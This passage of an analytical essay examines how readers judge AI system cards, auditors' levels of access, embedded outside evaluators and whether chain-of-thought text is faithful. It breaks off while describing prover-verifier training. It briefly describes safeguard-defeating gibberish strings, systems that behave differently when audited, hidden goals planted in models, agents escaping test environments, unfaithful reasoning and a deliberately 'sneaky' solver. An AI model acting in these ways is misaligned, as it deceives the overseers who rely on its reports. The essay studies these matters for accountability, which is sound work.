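The auditor who compares the bank's files with its decisions has skills that the refused applicant lacks. Readers need even more skill to assess reports on language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making chemical or biological weapons of a known kind, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern making new ones. Deciding whether to believe this takes much longer than reading it.

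### What one finding asks of its reader

The finding rests on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it in the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept it below CB-2. The reader therefore has to consult Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is more than 200 pages long. There Anthropic explains that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A CB-2 model would functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. Anthropic holds its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", a qualification it does not repeat in the short passage on Opus 5.5.

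The definition of CB-2, a threshold in Anthropic's own framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, CB-2 used to be about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing its best scientist might have met the old threshold but not the new one, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent changes to the policy, so "not CB-2" may mean different things in two cards.

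Next, the reader needs to know how the testers drew out the model's abilities. A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because it had too little time or too few tools. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models without safeguards, so that testers don't mistake refusals for inability. The reader still needs to know whether a determined team would give the model more computing time than the testers did.

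The number of reports matters too. Suppose three specialists each worked with a model and all reported that it could not replace an expert. If their reports are independent, the calculation used earlier for 10,000 successes gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, for the share of specialists who would have said the opposite, so most of them still might have.

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside testers of the newer model. A reader who took METR's name as support for the finding on weapons would be mistaken, because METR (2026) looked at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had access for ten business days, did not try to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and let the company review and edit its summary before METR approved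 the final text.

Some details of weapons tests are too dangerous to publish, so the reader has to work out whether a missing detail is secret or was never measured.

These demands call for four kinds of competence.

| Competence | What it lets the reader judge | A likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | How much a given number of trials can show | Treating three agreeing specialists as proof |
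| Technical | Whether the testers drew out what the model can do | Taking a refusal for an inability |
| Domain | What stops people from making weapons, and whether the tests measure it | Taking a high score in designing RNA sequences for the ability to make a weapon |
| Institutional | Who set the threshold, who tested, who could edit the report and what they held back | Taking METR's work for a check on the weapons finding |

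Hardly anyone has all four. A virologist may not know how to get the best out of a language model, and an engineer who does may not know which steps in making a weapon are hard. Better writing can supply some of what is missing, such as a definition of CB-2 next to the finding, but it cannot enable a reader to judge whether designing RNA is a good test of the danger.

### Learning to talk like an expert

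The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as running its experiments. People with interactional expertise can't do the work, but they have talked with those who do long enough to discuss it fluently and follow the field's arguments.

Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists, tested the idea on himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell who the physicist was, and the other two picked Collins.

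A journalist or parliamentary adviser who informs the public, and who has spent years among biosecurity specialists, might therefore be able to judge a claim about replacing rare expert talent without ever having worked in a laboratory. But Collins only had to answer questions, while a critical reader of a system card may need to find a fault in somebody's data.

Collins and Evans rank knowledge gained only from reading technical papers well below interactional expertise, which comes from talking with specialists. Their example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa questioned the safety of the HIV drug AZT. He could find scientific papers that supported his doubts, but specialists no longer took those papers seriously, and he could not have learned that from reading them. Someone who reads a 200-page system card alone is in much the same position. She may understand each sentence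 and still not know which of the tests specialists find convincing.

### Choosing whom to believe

Most people will therefore have to rely on somebody else's reading. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher behind reliabilism, asked in a 2001 paper how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He found five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other;
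2. how many other experts agree with each;
3. what third parties think of their expertise, for example through degrees and other credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their past record.

The fourth is easy to apply to the weapons finding, since Anthropic sells the model it is judging. That is a reason to want another opinion, but it does not show that the finding is wrong. The first is harder to apply, because a critic without the full test results cannot answer Anthropic's case in detail.

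Goldman warns that additional experts add evidence only if they judge at least partly for themselves. Suppose an assessor declares a model to be below a threshold nine times out of ten when it is, and three times out of ten when it isn't. A novice who starts at 50% should be 75% confident that the model is below the threshold after one such verdict. A second such verdict from an assessor who worked independently should raise her confidence to 90%, but if the second assessor merely repeated the first, it should stay at 75%. METR's verdict on AI research falls between these cases, because METR ran its own tests but depended on Anthropic for access.

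An expert's past record is often a novice's best guide. Goldman points out that someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse came when an astronomer said it would. For CB-2 there is little to check, because if a company wrongly placed a model below the threshold, outsiders might find out only after someone had used the model to develop a weapon. A novice can still look at the company's record on smaller matters, such as whether it corrects its mistakes.

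### What users, builders and policymakers report

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 250 used generative AI, 94 built it or worked on products that contain it, and 56 worked on AI policy. 28% of the users said current transparency practices reflect their needs "very well", compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers.

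The researchers recruited most of the users and builders through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and most of the policymakers through their own acquaintances and participants' contacts. None of the groups is a random sample. Even if all three were, the margins of error would be about 6 percentage points for users, 10 for builders and 13 for policymakers. The survey is decent evidence of a gap between users and the other two groups, but shows no real difference between builders and policymakers.

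It also measures satisfaction rather than comprehension. A reader might be satisfied with a system card she has misread, or dissatisfied because she has understood it well enough to see what is missing.

Other answers bear more directly on competence. Only 29% of users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. Users who knew of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, and builders rated it at 80. Of the 400, 121 did not know whether independent audits were available for an AI tool they used. People who don't know whether an independent audit exists can hardly use Goldman's second kind of evidence.

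Users may also want information that a system card is not designed to give. For an everyday question to a chatbot, 72% of users put its sources among the three most useful things to see, and only 12% chose information about what the tool should not be used for. For a health question, the 12% rose to 44%. Both kinds of information help users decide whether to rely on a particular answer, whereas the finding on CB-2 helps people judge whether Anthropic should have released the model.

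### When explanations mislead trained people

Technical training helps, but less than one might hope. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools for explaining models, one of them SHAP, and then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. The researchers had planted faults in the data, for instance by replacing some people's ages with 38, the average, which made being 38 look unusually good for a person's income in the charts. One participant admitted not knowing why, but accepted the result because, the participant said, the explanation clearly showed it.

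A simpler model does not solve the problem either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either how it calculated its price or only the result. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at predicting its prices. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, such as overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra detail overloaded these people, since pointing out the unusual apartments helped.

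People who could work out the model's price for an altered apartment would have one of the abilities hardest to fake on Hills's list, but they did not use it to check whether the price was sensible. This is a difficulty for anyone who treats the ability to predict a model as the mark of understanding it.

Later studies found similar problems among professionals and a possible remedy. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians made 73% of the diagnoses correctly. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by about 11 points. When the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, often irrelevant ones, the drop was about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023)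 had 731 people solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI that sometimes erred. Explanations reduced blind reliance on the AI when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze.

The maze study suggests that a disclosure should make checking a claim much easier than investigating it from scratch. The passage on Opus 5.5 does not meet this standard for most readers, because they must find and understand a second long document before they can start checking.

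### Different cards for different readers

One response is to present the same evidence differently to different people. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on how to report tests of AI and built a website that gathers published results. Between February and April 2026, they also interviewed 12 technical evaluators, engineers and people in policy, according to the main text, or 10 according to the abstract. The interviews helped to separate information people need for their work from information that is merely useful, and to show how this differs between readers.

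Ten of the interviewees discussed how headline scores can mislead readers. A reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" may think the score covers a whole family of tests. On the website, readers can trace the score back through five levels and find that it measures accuracy on the advanced part of one test, MATH-500, as compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The site has one view for researchers and another for policy readers. It also flags missing settings and shows whether a developer or an outsider reported each score.

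Flags like these reduce the competence a reader needs. Someone who has never heard of sampling temperature, a setting that affects how randomly a model chooses its words, can still see that a result lacks the details needed to repeat it. The flags help less with domain competence, because a label can't establish whether a mathematics test measures what a school wants to know about a tutor. What interviewees say they need may also differ from what improves their judgement, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's results suggest.

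Shortening a disclosure does not by itself make it understandable to non-experts. Anthropic's Transparency Hub offers summaries of its system cards, and the one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 states that the company treats the model "as having CB-1 capabilities" and that "Autonomy threat model 1" is applicable. These phrases are useful shorthand for people who already know them, but someone who needs a summary probably doesn't.

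### What the law expects of deployers

A bank that uses the loan network is less free than the public to neglect competence. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who deal with AI systems know enough about them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such measures, and a revision of the Act followed in 2026. Neither wording requires anyone to test what the staff have learned.

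The duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, are more specific, though the revision postponed them. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

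Naming authority as well as competence is sensible, because an officer who understands the network but isn't allowed to overturn a refusal can't protect the applicant. But the articles do not say how to establish that an overseer is competent. A bank might cite a one-hour course that every officer attended, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study had far more training than that.

Wood and Rebera think that trained people can use opaque systems responsibly without understanding how they work. The users need good character, practised judgement and a minimum of knowledge about what the system does. Wood and Rebera draw on Aristotle, who thought that a person with practical wisdom sees what a situation calls for without working it out from rules. A military program may correctly identify enemy soldiers but miss a reason not to attack them. Nobody can train it on every such reason in advance, but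 armies already train people to notice such reasons.

Similarly, the loan officer can consider facts the network leaves out. She may learn that the applicant missed two payments while in hospital, and judge that they are weak evidence about future payments. Recognising errors in how the network uses its inputs is a different skill, and experience may not teach it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can develop skilled intuitions only where the environment is regular enough and they get adequate feedback. The officer gets feedback only on the borrowers she approves, and some of what she learns from it will be out of date once the developer replaces the network.

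Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that people can use up. A bank officer who reviews 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If the bank sends her only the 40 closest to the cut-off, she has twelve minutes for each. So her competence depends partly on how the bank organises her day.

### Specifying and examining understanding

If the law or a bank's own rules require understanding, somebody has to define what counts as understanding. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes writing such requirements into a system's design. Each requirement specifies who should understand what, for what purpose, how deeply, and with what help. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new energy technology well enough for their own responsibilities, although neither could do the other's job.

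Zhu and colleagues require evidence of understanding, because someone can give a correct answer, feel confident or find an explanation clear without understanding it. They illustrate the proposal only with two invented cases, so we don't yet know how well it works. To turn it into an examination, an organisation would also have to choose an assessor and decide when people must be tested again. The table shows what such an examination could look like for two readers.

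| | Loan officer who oversees the network | Parliamentary adviser who reads the Opus 5.5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find refusals that rest on wrong or missing facts | Say whether the evidence supports "not CB-2", and what else to ask for |
| Tools allowed | The file, the score, a tested explanation and a call to the applicant | Both cards, the policy and an hour with a biosecurity specialist |
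| Assessor | Someone outside the lending team | A public body that has no contract with the developer |
| Renewal | With every new version of the network | When the company changes a threshold or its method of testing |

To test the officer, the assessor could prepare 40 refused files and plant a fault in ten of them, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else. The officer might pass if she found at least eight of the ten faults and wrongly questioned no more than three of the other 30 files. Both limits are necessary because an officer who questioned every refusal would find all ten faults. One who decided by tossing a coin would find at least eight about one time in eighteen, but would almost never question three or fewer of the sound files.

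The tools allowed in an examination can decide its result. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which people did worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI. Another 2025 study, by Kestin and colleagues, found that students learned well from a structured AI tutor. An officer who always has an assistant program at work may reasonably use it in the examination. If the bank also expects her to notice when the assistant is wrong, she should have to do part of the examination without it.

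People can rehearse answers to an examination, and a bank that sets its own has a reason to make it easy. The assessor should therefore change the faults each time and keep them secret until the examination is over.

A group can meet a standard of understanding that no member would meet alone. Zhu and colleagues count a group as understanding something if its members have complementary knowledge, can find and combine it, can examine their disagreements, and can keep this ability when people leave. In one of their designs, the group tests each handover from one person to the next. This would help the advocacy group whose three analysts retired, because their successors would have to repeat the comparison of part-time and full-time workers before the analysts left. The group standard also suits system cards, because a statistician, an engineer, a biologist and someone who knows how AI companies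 work could assess the weapons finding together.

### An experiment on plainer disclosure

Many people assume that plainer disclosures would help readers judge AI systems better. Researchers could test this as follows.

1. They collect 20 findings of the kind that appear in system cards, each with a page of evidence. In half of them they plant a fault. For instance, the testers counted refusals as inability, or the outside tester examined a different risk.
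2. Specialists who do not know where the faults are confirm that the other ten findings follow from the evidence.
3. The researchers write every page in a developer's usual style and again in plain language, with exactly the same facts. A third group of readers gets the usual version and ten minutes with a specialist.
4. They assign users, builders and policymakers at random to one of the three conditions.
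5. Each reader says whether the evidence supports a finding and how sure she is. She also rates how clear the page was.

The researchers must count sound and faulty findings separately, because plain language could make both more convincing. The next table gives three invented results.

| | Usual style | Plain language, if it only persuades | Plain language, if it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound findings that readers accept | 60% | 85% | 76% |
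| Faulty findings that readers accept | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| Correct judgements overall | 55% | 55% | 73% |

In the middle column, readers would probably report that the new version met their needs much better, although their judgments were no better than before. Researchers could not use a satisfaction survey to distinguish this result from the one in the right column.

If each reader judged one finding, the experiment would need about 390 readers per condition in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% correct. With the 56 policymakers in Smith's survey, split between two versions, researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about 35 points. They would need fewer people if each judged several findings.

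They should then repeat the test with real cards whose mistakes were discovered later, since planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones. If ten minutes with a specialist helped readers much more than plain language did, governments would do better to pay for specialists the public can consult than to make developers rewrite their cards.

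## How much are outsiders allowed to examine?

Specialists can advise the public only on what a developer lets them examine. An auditor who can submit files to the loan network and read the scores can settle some questions about unfair treatment, but for others she needs the weights or the bank's records of who repaid.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access an auditor may receive. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives her the whole model, so she can read every weight, change any internal value and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information such as the model's code, training data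 and internal test results, and can include help from the developer's staff.

These levels of access can't be ranked from least to most, because someone can have all of a model's weights and none of its training data, or the reverse. Papers also define the levels differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access. Because the name of a level may mislead, an audit report should list what the auditor could use.

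Suppose an auditor suspects that the loan network treats some applicants unfairly.

| Access | A claim she can test | What she still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Changing "full-time" to "part-time" in a file lowers its score | Whether part-time workers repay less often |
| Some internal values | The network carries no trace of an applicant's sex | How the network uses the traces it does carry |
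| All the weights | A particular combination of units produces the deduction for part-time work | Which old records led the network to learn it |
| Documents and staff | Part-time workers repay as often as full-time workers with the same score | How the network would score a new kind of file |

With queries alone, an auditor can submit each of 1,000 files twice, once as full-time and once as part-time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* considers this kind of access the least an auditor needs, because it yields evidence about the system under audit. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, since Slack and colleagues built classifiers that fool LIME by behaving differently on its queries than on real data.

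An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a system that isn't designed to deceive her. Suppose the network takes 0.04 off the scores of part-time workers over 50 and adds 0.04 to those of younger ones. If the two groups are equally large, an auditor who reports only the average difference will find nothing. Casper and colleagues warn that a biased system can pass simple statistical tests like this.

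Rare faults are even harder to find. Suppose the network penalises part-time work only when a recent move coincides with a certain level of debt, which happens in one file out of 5,000. A random sample of 1,000 files has an 18% chance of including at least one such case. An auditor with the weights can search for one using the same calculus as in training. She holds the weights fixed and adjusts a file step by step until the gap between its full-time and part-time scores is as wide as possible.

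For the loan network, this advantage is modest because a file contains only twenty facts, so she could estimate the same rates of change with a few dozen queries. White-box access matters more for language models. Casper and colleagues describe searches that found strings of apparent gibberish that defeat a model's safeguards. A person typing ordinary sentences would almost certainly miss these strings. Auditors who can train a model further may also bring out harmful abilities that its safety training had only hidden.

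Examining a network's internal values can also help rule out a suspected problem. If no classifier can recover an applicant's sex from those values, the applicant's score can hardly depend on it. Casper and colleagues make this argument about a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. The argument depends on how thorough the search is, since a weak classifier could miss information that the network uses.

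The applicants are most likely to complain that the bank refuses part-time workers who would have repaid as reliably as the full-time workers it accepts. Querying the network or examining its weights can't settle that, because the evidence is in the repayment records. Only the developer's staff or their documents can show whether anyone noticed the problem before the developer sold the network.

In January 2024 Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading model that had gone beyond queries and limited documents. Anyone can now download the weights of models that nearly match the best closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined supplied all the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A university in Abu Dhabi, however, says it has released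 the weights, code, training data and methods of six models, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026).

### What the leading companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two team members scored each company separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

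The average score in 2025 was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Smith and colleagues cite the 17-point fall since 2024 as evidence that companies have not improved, but it exaggerates how much companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. Four companies were also new to the Index. They scored 32, 26, 14 and 14 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and without them the average would have been about 49. All 14 companies in the 2024 Index wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score, but only seven did in 2025.

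Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined, but it repeats the Foundation Model Transparency Index's result, so it is not independent evidence. The December 2025 edition of the Transparency Index appears to be the latest.

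All 13 companies published their terms of use and a log of changes. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memory. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model.

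IBM scored 95 on the Index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, IBM earned every point, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most three each. A company gets the same credit for naming the firm that supplied its computers as for revealing how much its training data overlaps with its tests. The total therefore doesn't show which facts a company disclosed, and a company with a high score may still have left out one that an auditor needs.

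### What model cards leave out

Most models come from smaller developers. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 75,000 models that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Fewer than half had a model card, but those with one accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then used a program to search the 32,111 cards for words that indicate each of the usual sections.

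| Section | Share of all cards that have it | Share among the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model, but much less often how well it worked or where it failed. Software had generated about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact. The effort required doesn't excuse these gaps, since a member of the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each.

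Newer samples show better coverage but similar gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three quarters of the cards mentioned safety, often with only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content and no account of how anyone had tested it. More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation. In a smaller sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% described the model's architecture, but over 80% had nothing on how to interpret its workings.

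### Reasons for withholding

Companies give several reasons for keeping information back, and each justifies less secrecy than it might seem to.

One reason for limiting outsiders' access is commercial. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because information about training and computing power is commercially sensitive. That is a fair reason not to publish the information, but a weak one for keeping it from an auditor. Accountants routinely see their clients' secrets under contracts that forbid disclosure. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, since rivals regularly recruit them. IBM's record shows that a company can publish far more than most competitors do, but IBM put the cost of building its model at about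 $10 million, so its secrets may be worth less than those of a company at the frontier.

Security is a stronger reason, because nobody can recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them, and further training on a few harmful examples can undo most of its safety training. Companies can still stretch the argument. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for silence on other indicators in the Index, yet they were among the eight of its 13 companies that described how they protect their weights from theft. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their tests remotely, or bring auditors on site, as nuclear plants do with international inspectors.

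The bank would also have to protect its customers' privacy, but an auditor rarely needs to know who they are. She could write her tests using invented files in the same format, then have the bank run them on the real files and return only totals. Totals can still expose people in small groups. If only three part-time nurses applied, a neighbour might guess who the figures describe.

A lender may fear that applicants will game a rule once they know it, but only some rules can be gamed. Paying off debts to raise a score probably makes an applicant a safer borrower, but rewording the stated purpose of a loan does not. The bank could therefore disclose that it considers debt but not that it considers the wording. Auditors also need to keep some test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass without fixing the underlying fault.

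Smith and colleagues list legal exposure among companies' possible reasons for withholding information. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. The risk of lawsuits explains the silence, but it isn't a good excuse, because the writers whose books a company copied have a particularly good claim to know. Liability can also discourage testing. If a court can use a company's test results against it, the company may be safer not running the tests. Lawmakers can remove that incentive by making the tests compulsory.

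### What the law requires

Most legal duties concern documents and depend on a system's purpose or size. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the loan network's developer to give the bank instructions that include the network's known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The July 2026 revision postponed this duty to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

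Article 86 lets people like the applicant ask for a clear explanation of the part the system played in the bank's decision and of the decision's main elements. They can't demand the weights or repayment records they would need to check the explanation. Regulators can demand a high-risk system's training and test data, and even its source code if the other evidence proves insufficient.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training and, with some exceptions for open models, to prepare technical documentation for regulators. They must also give documentation to businesses that build on their models. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, links this duty to the decline in what suppliers disclose.

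American states have focused on the largest models. Chae and colleagues note that the EU's rules on disclosing safety risks apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's to those above 10²⁶. Training the small loan network on a million old records takes a few billion operations, so these rules would not protect the applicant.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, and Illinois adds mandatory audits from 2028.

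### Evaluators inside the companies

The largest recent change in access is voluntary. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

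Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The comparison is weak on authority, because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank cannot dismiss her.

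Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun to give METR this access. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will see much of what Anthropic's own risk team sees, but not data about users, legal matters or the architecture of the models. METR therefore seems to get more access to documents and staff than to the inside of the model. METR will publish its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot forbid this, though it can ask METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance.

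These terms are better than those of METR's short review of Opus 5.5, and they answer part of Gyges's objection. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, but METR's departure would be hard to hide.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is more questionable. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Yet it will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two have had a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

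OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, gives both accounts. One of those two employees says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, access to staff is worth less to evaluators, because employees will tell them less.

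On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September. That may well be true, since the accord is weaker than Altman's pledge.

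### Can private access inform the public?

Anthropic wants evaluators to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about information it keeps private. Suppose the bank does the same and lets one auditor see everything if she keeps the details secret. If she reports only that she found no unfair treatment, the applicant has one more opinion to weigh. She could instead report that she compared 1,000 pairs of files, that the largest difference was 0.01 and that the bank withheld its record of overturned refusals. The applicant would then know what she established and what she could not examine.

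Confidential access can make a claim known to the public, but it does not let the public investigate further for itself. If someone asks a new question, such as whether the network is fair to people who have just moved house, only the auditor can look for the answer.

Evidence could show whether the public is right to believe such claims. An outside body could have a developer hide known faults in a model, as Marks and colleagues hid a goal, and count how many the embedded evaluators find. A report of no faults would be much more credible from a team that had found nine out of ten hidden faults than from one that had found three.

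Before a model's release, evaluators could also predict how often its agents will break out of their test environments over the next six months, publish a digital fingerprint of the written forecast so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and reveal the forecast when the period ends. People who know nothing about the model could then compare the forecast with the incidents, as long as the company has to report them. The loan auditor could do the same with a forecast of the gap between refusals of part-time and full-time workers in the next quarter.

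The published reports should also include some unfavourable findings, if there are any. Twenty favourable reports are strong evidence only if the evaluators would have published unfavourable ones, which is less likely when the company can choose lenient evaluators or end a contract before the report appears. Each report should therefore state who paid for the work, what the evaluators asked to see and what the company refused.

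## Does a model's written reasoning show how it works?

An auditor who finds something in the loan network's weights or test results still has to explain it to the applicant in plain terms. Many language models seem to make this step unnecessary, because they write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Unlike the other ways of learning about a model, it offers what looks like the model's own account of why it gave its answer, in words that people can read without technical training.

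Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that reads each file and reasons in writing before it decides. For the refused applicant, it writes that debts of $12,000 are 30% of an income of $40,000 and that she has missed two payments, so the bank should refuse. A loan officer can check this in seconds. The officer then changes only the postcode on the file and runs the model several times. It approves the loan every time, writing that debts are only 30% of income and that two missed payments are not many. Both texts are clear, but neither mentions the postcode, which changed the decision.

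### Legibility, faithfulness and coverage

A chain of thought can have three separate virtues.

- **Legibility:** a stated reader can follow and check it correctly with stated time and tools.
- **Faithfulness:** it reports what caused the answer.
- **Coverage:** it includes everything that mattered.

The texts about the applicant are legible but not faithful. If the first text had mentioned her postcode but not her eighteen months in the job, which also counted against her, it would have been faithful in what it included, but its coverage would have been poor. A text in a private shorthand could be faithful and complete but illegible.

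Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model score chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. A text gets full marks for coverage if someone with the user's expertise could reach the same answer from it without having to work out any important step themselves. The researchers used only hard questions that the models had answered correctly, because on an easy question the text may play no part in reaching the answer. All five models got at least 97% of the possible marks for legibility and 95% for coverage. The scores fell, as they should, when the researchers garbled the texts or removed steps.

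A text can score high for coverage in this sense without being faithful. The text without the postcode might score well, because a reader could get from the applicant's debts and missed payments to a refusal. Emmons and colleagues say that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. Researchers therefore have to test it indirectly.

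### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Legibility is easier to test, because researchers can ask people to check solutions and count their mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they trained a model with a reward for correct answers only, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but became slower and less accurate with later ones.

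The researchers then trained a large model, the solver, and a much smaller one, the checker, together in rounds. In the main runs, the checker had about a thousandth of the solver's computing power.

1. The researchers train the checker on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They tell the solver to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful solver should write correct solutions that convince the checker, and a sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that convince it.
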